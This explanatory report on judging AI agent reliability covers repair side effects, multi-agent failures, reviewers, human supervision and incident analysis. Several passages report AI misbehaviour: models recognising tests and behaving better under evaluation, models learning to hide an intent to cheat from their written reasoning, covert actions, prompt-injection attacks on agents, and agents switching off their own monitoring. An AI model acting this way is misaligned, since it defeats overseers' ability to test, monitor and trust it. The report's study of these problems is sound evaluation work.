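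General test scores are a poor guide to whether a repair changed only the behaviour it targeted. *PatchBench* (2026) measures the side effects of patches that suppress a bad behaviour by altering a model's internal activity while it runs. With one method, scores on a standard knowledge test fell by only 0.07 and 0.52 points in two models, while a score for handling harmless requests close to the repaired failure fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an edit to a model's factual knowledge that made it more willing to endorse harmful actions, although its scores on a persona test barely changed. Screening the training data may also fail to catch side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) reports an automated search for datasets that look ordinary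 but change a model's behaviour in another domain, and warns that there are too many possible side effects to check.

Editing an agent's written instructions, without changing its weights, can have similar results. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), one added lesson fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, and another fixed 26 and broke 46. The lessons did not target the tasks that broke. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs.

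After retraining a system, a company therefore can't assume that evidence from before the repair still counts, and if it does, it will usually be too confident. When the server company restarts its count after fine-tuning the agent, it has to check the repaired behaviour as well as everything else. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after a software update meant to stop them from doing so.

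Broad effects can also be helpful. Wang and colleagues used about 200 examples of good answers to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But they checked the result with tests like those that had revealed the misalignment, so the effect on other behaviour is less clear.

### Models that recognise tests

Fixed code can recognise a test too. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran cleanly only during it. But engineers wrote that code deliberately, and investigators could find it. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

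In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 report on testing that model, contains a similar finding. In about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor, the model's responses expressed suspicion of a test. When researchers suppressed its internal signals of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

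A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones in six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper also cites a case from a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

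Nobody can yet compare these rates well between models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that 11.25 percent of the variation in its measurements came from which model had produced the examples of real use, and that this choice could change which model seemed best at recognising tests. A question that drew out recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

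The company has a 1 percent doubt that the server agent is secretly of a bad type, one that makes a destructive error in every thousand unwatched tasks. How much testing reduces that doubt depends on how often the bad type recognises a test. Suppose the company runs 30,000 sandboxed tasks without an approver and sees no error. If the bad type recognises 90 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through the other 3,000 without an error. The company's doubt then falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, and the expected loss with full permissions drops to roughly $1.20 per task, well below the $5 saving. If the bad type recognises every test, both types pass with near certainty, so the doubt stays at 1 percent and the expected loss at about $20, even after a million more such tests.

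When a model recognises a test, its behaviour there is no longer reliable evidence of how it will behave in use. The test usually makes the model seem safer than it is. It can also make the model seem more dangerous, since a model that takes a sandbox for a game might delete a database there that it would leave alone on a real server. More realistic tests help with both errors. The supervised log isn't a perfect substitute, because the approver's presence is also a clue that the model is being watched.

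### Failing to find an ability

An engineer can often show that a script cannot delete files by reading it and finding no command that deletes them. Evaluators can infer that a model cannot do something only from failed attempts to make it do so, and the result depends heavily on how they try.

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the programming tasks with one harness and 34.9 percent with the other. An evaluator who had tried only the second would have underestimated its success rate by nearly half. Another model's score rose from 20.4 to 31.4 percent when the researchers raised its temperature from zero to one. Extra attempts make a similar difference. On the business tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7 percent of attempts but solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. When Li, Ko and colleagues trained it further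 on such tasks, its success rate per attempt rose to 60.8 percent.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore defines an agent's ability relative to a budget, which sets how many attempts it gets and how many times it may interact with its surroundings in each. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of failures, however long, does not show that the chance of success is zero, and that repeated attempts with today's model put no limit on what further training could achieve. For example, a model that breaks into a certain network on 3 percent of attempts will fail 20 tests in a row more than half the time, yet an attacker who can try 100 times has a 95 percent chance of getting in.

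Here the error makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and it affects capability gates most. The right statistic depends on the gate. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89 percent of the business tasks at least once and 11 percent on every attempt. The first figure should be used to judge what an attacker could do with the model, and the second to decide whether to let it issue refunds without supervision.

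Taken too far, this argument would make every negative result worthless, since a better prompt might always exist. Evaluators can avoid this by stating in advance how much effort they will put into tools, attempts and further training, and by matching that effort to what a serious attacker could manage. People can then debate how much effort the standard of proof should require before they see the result.

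### One weakness in every copy

All copies of a fixed program share its faults. In January 1990, a single programming error disrupted AT&T's long-distance telephone network for about nine hours because all 114 of its main switches ran the same software. Copies of a model also share their weights, but they act on text from strangers, so a shared weakness can be triggered in many more ways. In a public competition that Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 agents with hidden or misleading instructions, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Successful attacks often worked on other models too, and an attack that works on different developers' models is very likely to work on identical copies of one model.

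A fleet's record is weaker evidence when its copies share a weakness. Suppose 100 companies each run a copy of the server agent, and in 30 days the copies complete 3 million tasks without a destructive error. That record may not justify full permissions, because all the copies read the same supplier's release notes every night, and one night a sentence in the notes could lead the model to delete a database. The record covers only 30 nights of exposure to that kind of failure, so by the 3/*n* rule it rules out only a rate above one bad night in ten. If the sentence works on half of the copies, the fleet loses 50 databases, worth $100 million, in one night.

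The record may still give the right average failure rate, but assuming that failures will happen one at a time greatly understates the worst case. However, a failure in one copy is a warning about all of them, and a developer can withdraw or repair every copy at once.

### What learned systems offer in return

A company can put an agent back into exactly the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with an employee or an airliner in a storm. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs for one paper. Repetition is probably the most trustworthy of the new kinds of evidence, because anyone with access can count the failures without interpreting anything. It measures how often an agent fails in the situations the tester has built, but it does not correct for unrepresentative tasks or a model that recognises the tests.

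Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it. When OpenAI rewarded a version of its o3-mini model for insecure code, the model's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, according to Wang and colleagues. Alarming reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but its absence is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI researchers reported that year that a model penalised in training for writing down an intention to cheat can learn to leave the intention out and still cheat.

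An agent's stated confidence is even weaker evidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own success from 0 to 100 after each task. On the customer-service tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. So the server company shouldn't replace its approver with a rule that the agent must ask for help when it feels unsure.

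Researchers can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns and found one, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity sometimes rose before their test questions revealed any misbehaviour, so a developer could use it as an early warning during training. Low activity is not yet good evidence for passing a gate, because they found the pattern by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and a different kind of misbehaviour might leave it unchanged.

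### How standards bodies have responded

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called *learning assurance*. Since nobody can trace a requirement to a weight, the developer must instead show that it controlled the training process, that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will work, and that the model performs well enough on data not used in training. EASA proposed detailed guidance in NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. In 2026, Zietsman still describes the guidance as a proposal.

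The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a similar joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which Zietsman lists with a target date of December 2026. The standard replaces a complete list of requirements with a complete description of the operating conditions. Developers would trace data and models instead of lines of code, and meet statistical limits on performance instead of showing that the same input always gives the same output.

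Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional form that ISO can later turn into a full standard or withdraw. It extends earlier car-safety standards, including SOTIF, to AI. Al-Refai and colleagues explain that SOTIF covers hazards from incomplete specifications as well as broken parts, and that a system should detect when it has left its intended operating conditions and switch to a safe fallback.

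All of these documents require someone to describe the operating conditions. That is feasible for a camera that detects runways, but much harder for an agent that reads arbitrary web pages and can use new tools. Rabanser and colleagues see this problem in the classical definition of reliability, which is the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. They argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent, what mix of tasks to expect or where the operating conditions end. They propose measuring consistency and similar properties now and letting the formal definitions follow, as happened with ordinary software. The server company can describe its operating conditions more easily than most, because it can list its own machines and limit what the agent reads.

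In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, participants said that an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Participants also noted that the prompts and tool records investigators need may contain sensitive information. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on malfunctions and unintended actions, and to study what companies should log. NIST has set no deadlines.

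Until that guidance exists, the server company can save the model version, the agent's instructions, the state of the servers and every command. After an incident, engineers could restore that setup in a sandbox and run the task 1,000 times. If the agent deletes the database in 30 runs, they can estimate a 3 percent failure rate for that situation and measure a repair against it. If it never does, they can conclude only that the rate in the sandbox is probably below 3 in 1,000, and the original deletion remains unexplained.

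## Testing whether added autonomy or an added part is worth its risk

A company can put an agent in the same situation many times, so it can run the same tasks with and without a proposed addition, such as a second agent, a reviewer or more autonomy. The system with the addition should have to outperform the simpler one at the same cost. The company should also weigh each failure by its severity, because a system that fails less often can still do more harm.

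Suppose the server agent may take only reversible actions. In 10,000 tasks it restarts the wrong service 100 times, at $10 each. With a second agent to plan the work, it restarts the wrong service only 20 times but also makes one destructive error, which costs $2,000. Failures fall from 100 to 21, but the loss rises from $1,000 to $2,200. A single destructive error might be bad luck, so the company would want more runs before rejecting the planner.

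### Switching one part on and off

Both versions of the system should use the same model, tools and instructions, and start from the same saved state. They should also get the same computing budget, because a second agent uses computing time that the first could have used to check its own work. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing designs that differ by one agent, to isolate that agent's effect, and adjusting performance for the resources each design uses. If the company wants to add both a stronger model and a reviewer, it has to test the system with neither, each alone, and both to find out which helped. Each version also needs repeated runs, because an unchanged agent's scores can vary by several points.

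Ordinary tasks seldom lead to a destructive error, so they are a poor test of whether a reviewer would stop one. The company could deliberately mix 100 destructive commands with ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer lets through. If the reviewer misses 10, its true miss rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. The company should also count the good commands that the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every error.

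Researchers already insert errors to study how groups of agents fail. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a tool trained on runs with inserted faults and replays of other runs to find the step that caused a failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AEGIS, which turns known categories of failure into errors that a tester can insert. For the server company, the best source of test errors is the list of commands that its approver has refused, because errors that engineers invent may be easier to recognise than the ones the agent really makes.

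### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four team arrangements. In one, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. They kept the prompts and tools the same across the 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark they tested.

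| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis suits a team because the work divides easily. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of dependent steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Averaged over all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents,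 but the results ranged from a 70 percent loss to an 81 percent gain.

The server agent's work is closest to the command-line tasks, which include system administration. Those results are among the least certain, because each combination covered only 20 tasks, so its success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points. Each step in moving a database also depends on the one before, which is a reason to expect little from a team. Checking the logs of 50 separate machines is more like the financial work.

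Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This rule correctly predicted the outcome for 94 percent of model and benchmark pairs in software repair and command-line work. But the office tasks are a partial exception, and the statistical relationship behind the rule became much less certain when they accounted for having only six benchmarks. The 45 percent figure is better used as a reason to test a team of agents sceptically than as a cutoff for ruling one out.

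On average, separate agents failed on 63 percent of tasks, compared with 53 percent for a single agent and 54 percent for teams with a coordinator. The coordinator removed most of the added failures, but it did not make the team more reliable than one agent. These differences are much smaller than those in a measure of error amplification, which was 17.2 times for separate agents and 4.4 times with a coordinator. That measure uses the text the agents produce to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and does not count failed tasks.

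The comparison probably makes the teams look more efficient than they are. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but they also report that single agents achieved between 1.6 and 5 times as many successes for the same amount of text. They also counted a wrong answer about a company's revenue the same as a damaged system, so the results don't show whether a team is safer.

### How groups of agents fail

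In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. With experts' help, they analysed 150 of the records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The experts' labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A language model labelled the full collection, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), so the figures for how common each failure is depend on that model's labels.

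A company can use Cemri and colleagues' catalogue to know which failures to look for, but not to decide whether to use several agents. A single agent can also ignore an instruction or stop too early, and the catalogue alone does not show how much less often it would have done so on the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues also studied models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. They argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail. That is plausible, but testing it requires comparisons with newer models.

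Later work supports the emphasis on checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same categories to agents that diagnose faults, reports that verification failures were strongly associated with failure of the whole task. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, criticism from its peers led an agent to abandon a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

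An added part can also bring failures that the simpler system could not have. *MASLab* (2025) tested one multi-agent method, using a small model, in which an agent first has to name the members of the team in a fixed format, a step that a single agent doesn't need. Formatting errors accounted for more than half of the failures on two of the three sets of questions. The researchers chose this case because it was unusually bad, and a stronger model would probably do better.

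Kim and colleagues measured both the errors that coordination prevents and the errors it introduces. Agents with a coordinator left out information they needed in 8 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 25 percent for a single agent, and had coordination failures in 2 percent of cases. When the agents could also talk to one another, coordination failures rose to 12 percent. By these measures, adding the coordinator looks worthwhile, but also letting the agents talk to one another does not.

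Some evidence also supports using larger groups of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the amount of text each agent needed to build an application fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. This suggests that agents can divide such work efficiently, but larger teams used more text in total, and the scaling result does not cover failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues for making systems reliable through redundancy and consensus instead of improving each agent. Whether redundancy works depends on how often the agents make the same mistake.

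The server company should also draw up a list of failures for its own system, since its agents may fail in ways that a general list omits. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a method that derives such a list automatically from a system's records. On one benchmark, the resulting categories matched experts' labels better than the categories people had written for that benchmark.

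### A reviewer with the same blind spots

The server company might replace its human approver with a second agent that reviews every command. Suppose the first agent issues 10 destructive commands per million tasks. With full permissions and no reviewer, the expected loss is again $20 per task. If the reviewer misses 10 percent of the destructive commands, one per million tasks gets through and the expected loss falls to $2. If it misses 60 percent, six per million get through and the expected loss is $12, which is more than the $5 saving. Ignoring the reviewer's own cost, the company can drop human approval only if the miss rate is below 25 percent.

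A reviewer's miss rate depends on which errors it reviews. Suppose that 56 percent of the first agent's destructive commands come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, such as mistaking a live database for an old copy. The reviewer misses all of those and 10 percent of the rest, or about 60 percent overall. A test that included only other errors would show a miss rate of 10 percent. Adding a second reviewer with the same misunderstanding would reduce the overall miss rate only from about 60 to 56 percent.

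Separately written programs can share mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Over a million further tests, 23 versions were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

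About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. These were mathematical mistakes, and the versions that shared faults came from both universities, so keeping the programmers apart did not prevent them.

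Redundancy still helped substantially. The average version failed on about 700 inputs per million. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37, making it 19 times more reliable. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been more than 600 times more reliable.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program, as the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions from one model may well have more in common than those the 27 students wrote for the experiment.

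*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models agree when both are wrong. Errors were substantially more correlated when the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. They were also more correlated when both models were accurate, so the reviewers most able to catch a worker's mistakes are also more likely to share them. A strong model from a different developer is probably a better reviewer than a copy of the worker, but a company still has to measure how often it misses the worker's real errors.

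A different kind of check may be more useful than a different model. The script that compares databases before and after a task works without interpreting the agent's plan, so it can catch a deletion that both agents thought was harmless, and good backups would still let the company undo it. But a poor check can be worse than none if people trust it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that developers could make an unreliable system look trustworthy by adding superficial monitoring that nobody has properly validated.

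### How more autonomy changes the supervisor

When the company drops approval, the approver no longer judges each command, but he still has to notice when something goes wrong and take over. A test of the agent alone would not show how well he does that.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this problem. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, with people working alongside the automation in a setting such as air traffic control or supervising drones. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems from less to more automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking by performance. On their scale, 1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse performance.

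People generally did better with more automation while it worked (an average of 0.51), and worse with more when it broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The averages were further apart, at 0.68 and −0.90, in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. This is probably because people who choose the actions themselves keep a better understanding of what the system is doing. Dropping approval for the server agent would be a similar change, since the approver currently has the final say on every command.

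The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people coped with a breakdown, and most of the participants were students. The method used ranks, so it can't show how much worse people became. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that people using partly automated cars looked away from the road much more often in some studies, while other studies found no such increase.

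Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more recent field data on users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by stepping in when they need to rather than approving each step.

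That reading is reasonable, but the data can't show that the new style is as safe. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to approve or monitor, and the experienced users may have had harder tasks. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or a correction, and some interrupted because it was slow. Interruptions for these reasons don't show that a user would notice a dangerous command in time. If a server agent can delete a database in a second, interrupting it afterwards is useless unless the company can undo the deletion.

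People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. In agents that Anthropic's other customers build on its models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which may partly compensate, though Anthropic notes that it may not ask at the right moments. The figures also rely on Claude's classification of the data and may leave out human review that Anthropic can't see.

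The server company can run its own comparison. One group of staff approves commands as before, while another supervises an agent that runs without approval in a realistic copy of the company's systems. After a month, the company makes the agent do something destructive without warning the staff, and measures how long each group takes to notice, stop it and restore the data. It should also slip destructive commands into the approvers' normal queue to see how many they miss. Someone who reviews 1,000 commands a day may approve some without checking them properly. If he would miss a fifth of the destructive ones, dropping approval adds only the risk from the four fifths he would have caught.

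### Whether added safeguards can prevent accidents

A company can test each addition carefully and still end up with a system that fails in ways no test covered. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, small failures will inevitably combine into large ones. The parts of these systems interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. A safeguard added to such a system is another part that can contribute to an accident. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

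Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied *high-reliability organisations*, which run complex and dangerous operations with few accidents. They observed air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, and credited the good safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and prompt reporting of small errors. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. If the researchers are right, a company can add parts safely as long as its people keep looking for problems and have the authority to stop the work.

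Admirers of high-reliability organisations and followers of Perrow can both explain away almost any record. After an accident, the admirers can say that the organisation was not careful enough. Perrow's followers can respond to a long safe period by saying that the system was not very tightly coupled, or that the accident is still to come. A company that wants to learn which view fits its own system has to decide in advance what would count as evidence.

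Losses that occurred even though every part worked as designed would support Perrow's view, as would losses that a safeguard helped cause. *The Ineliminable Anchor* also raises the first possibility. The company can look for harmful combinations of faults by inserting two at a time. If two faults are harmless separately but together destroy a database, and new pairs keep turning up after each repair, more safeguards are unlikely to solve the problem. This search soon becomes laborious, since a system with 10 parts has 45 pairs and one with 20 parts has 190, along with 1,140 groups of three. It also misses connections that the testers don't know about. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, for example, communicated through a route that OpenAI had not intended.

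The high-reliability view would gain support if staff caught most of the inserted faults early, including unfamiliar ones, and if losses per task kept falling while the system gained parts. A low loss rate alone would be weaker evidence, because a tightly coupled system can also run for years before its first disaster. Nuclear regulators track the total effect of small changes, and the company should do the same by comparing the current system with the original as well as with last month's version.

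Jamieson and Skraaning side with Perrow in considering complex systems essentially unpredictable. Even so, a software company can easily loosen the coupling, which a reactor operator often cannot do. If the server company holds every deletion for 24 hours, someone has a day to notice a mistake even if the agent, the reviewer and the supervisor are all wrong at first.

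## Judging a single incident

After an incident, people tend to argue about whether to restrict the system before they agree on what happened. A company can avoid some of this by answering five questions in order. What happened, according to records the system could not alter? Did someone instruct the action, did an attacker induce it, or neither? Would it have happened if the system had had less autonomy or fewer parts? Can it happen elsewhere? How bad could it have been?

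Suppose the server company gave its agent full permissions and stopped requiring approval for its actions because the supplier claimed that the agent makes only one destructive error in 100 million tasks. After 200 days and 200,000 tasks, the agent deletes a customer database.

### Records the system could not alter

Air crash investigators start with the flight recorders, which take their data from the aircraft's sensors and cannot be edited by the crew. An AI agent, however, often writes part of its own record. The server agent might report that it removed an unused copy and be wrong, even if nothing in its reasoning suggests deceit. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, not as evidence. The database's log is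 better evidence because the agent did not write it.

Such logs show what changed but rarely why. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance on incidents in AI training and testing. They recommend keeping the model's weights, the environment it ran in, tamper-resistant records of its reasoning and tool calls, and the actions that a safeguard rejected. According to the National Law Review, they also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Using a different family is sensible because related models tend to share mistakes.

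### Instructed, induced or neither

An agent can delete a database because an employee told it to, because an attacker planted an instruction in something it read, or because deletion was a step towards some other task. The damage is the same, but each cause calls for a different remedy. If an employee gave a bad order, the company should look at who can give the agent orders. If an attacker planted an instruction, the company should limit what the agent reads or what it can do afterwards. If nobody asked for the deletion, the company has reason to doubt the model itself.

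The agencies' guidance defines a super intelligence (SI) control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition of an incident does not require damage, so an agent that only switched off its own monitoring could qualify. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance is voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

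Under this definition, a deletion caused by text an attacker planted is not a control incident. TechRadar's contributor objects that this leaves a blind spot for the organisations that suffer the damage. The exclusion makes sense for judging whether a model keeps to its limits without outside interference. But a company that counted only control incidents would underestimate how often its agent does harm.

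It is also hard to show that nobody told the agent to take an action. The server company would have to check everything the agent read before the deletion, including release notes and error messages from other companies' software. If the company did not save that text, it may never be able to rule out an attacker.

### Less autonomy or fewer parts

The company can investigate the role of autonomy by rerunning the task in a sandbox. If the agent deletes the database in 30 of 1,000 runs, a human approver who misses a fifth of destructive commands would have let through about six of those deletions. If the system included a second agent to plan the work, the company can also rerun the task without it. If the database is still deleted in about 30 runs, removing the planner would lose its benefits without preventing deletions.

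Almost any incident involving an unsupervised agent would have been less likely if a person had approved each step. That alone doesn't justify restoring approval, or the company would restore it after almost every mistake. The company still has to compare the losses that approval would prevent with its cost of $5 per task.

### Whether it can happen elsewhere

The FAA issues an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or change the use of a type of aircraft, if it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. It doesn't require a minimum number of accidents. A wing crack that grew from a badly designed joint meets the second requirement even if nobody has found another one yet, while a crack from a collision with a fuel truck does not.

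Copies of an AI model share their weights, so a fault in the weights almost automatically meets the second part. But an agent's "design" also includes its harness, instructions and permissions. If the server agent deleted the database because this company had mislabelled it, other customers are at little risk. If the model instead misreads a common way of naming databases, every customer that gives it full permissions has the same problem, though the problem is much smaller for a customer that allows only reversible actions. A successor trained on the same data may misread the names too.

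The nuclear industry once failed to pass on a warning from a single incident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Engineers at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same thing could happen elsewhere, but the warning did not reach the operators of similar plants. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half the reactor's core.

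### How close a near miss came

The NRC can measure how serious an event like the one at Davis-Besse was, even though it did no great harm. Its *accident sequence precursor* programme, which began in 1979, calculates the chance that an event would have led to core damage, given what had already failed.

An analyst starts with a model of the plant that contains the combinations of failures leading to core damage. The analyst treats equipment that failed in the event as failed, but gives equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. A pump that started during the event, for example, is still assigned its usual chance of not starting. If the resulting chance of core damage is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor, and if it is at least one in 1,000, as a significant precursor. For a fault that lasted for months, the analyst calculates how much it raised the chance of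 core damage over that period.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC calculated that this and other faults at the plant had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year.

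The server company can apply the same method to an agent stopped by its last barrier. Suppose a fixed-code check misses one destructive command in 100. The company also holds each deletion for 24 hours, during which a supervisor overlooks one bad deletion in ten. If the agent has full permissions, a bad deletion that goes through costs $2 million.

If the check refuses a destructive command, the calculation still includes the check's one-in-100 chance of failure. Multiplying that by the supervisor's one-in-ten chance of failure gives a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss, and an expected loss of $2,000. If the check misses the command and the supervisor catches it, the check counts as failed. The chance of a loss was then one in ten and the expected loss was $200,000, as much as the company saves in 40 days without approval. A log would show "no damage" for both events, but the second was 100 times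 as serious as the first.

The method assumes that the barriers fail independently, which they may not. It also assumes that an event meets each barrier only once, which fits a valve better than an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-100 chance of getting past the check, an agent that made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once, so the calculation for an agent should include the number of attempts.

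### What one failure proves

The supplier claimed one destructive error in 100 million tasks. At that rate, the expected number of errors in 200,000 tasks is 0.002, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.002) ≈ 0.2 percent.

The company can reasonably reject the claim. But what it needs to know is whether the rate is above the break-even figure of 2.5 per million. At that rate the expected number of errors is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is

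1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39 percent.

An error is therefore unsurprising for an agent that only just breaks even, and the deletion does not show whether approval should be required again. The 95 percent interval for the error rate is about 0.13 to 28 per million, so the true rate could be far below the break-even rate or 11 times that rate.

The interval still rules out the error rate the company had feared, one in every thousand unwatched tasks, since such an agent would have destroyed about 200 databases by now. At the top of the interval, leaving approval off has an expected loss of $56 per task, while restoring it unnecessarily wastes at most $5 per task. The simplest estimate, one error in 200,000 tasks, is twice the break-even rate. If the company has no other evidence, it should probably bring back approval while it investigates, though the deletion does not prove the agent unsafe.

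The supplier could object that the company is looking at its own record only because something went wrong. If 100 customers have each completed 200,000 tasks and this is the only destructive error among them, the error should be judged against all 20 million tasks. At the claimed rate, the chance of at least one error in that many tasks is 18 percent, which is too high to reject the claim. The company should ask for those customers' records before it accepts this defence.

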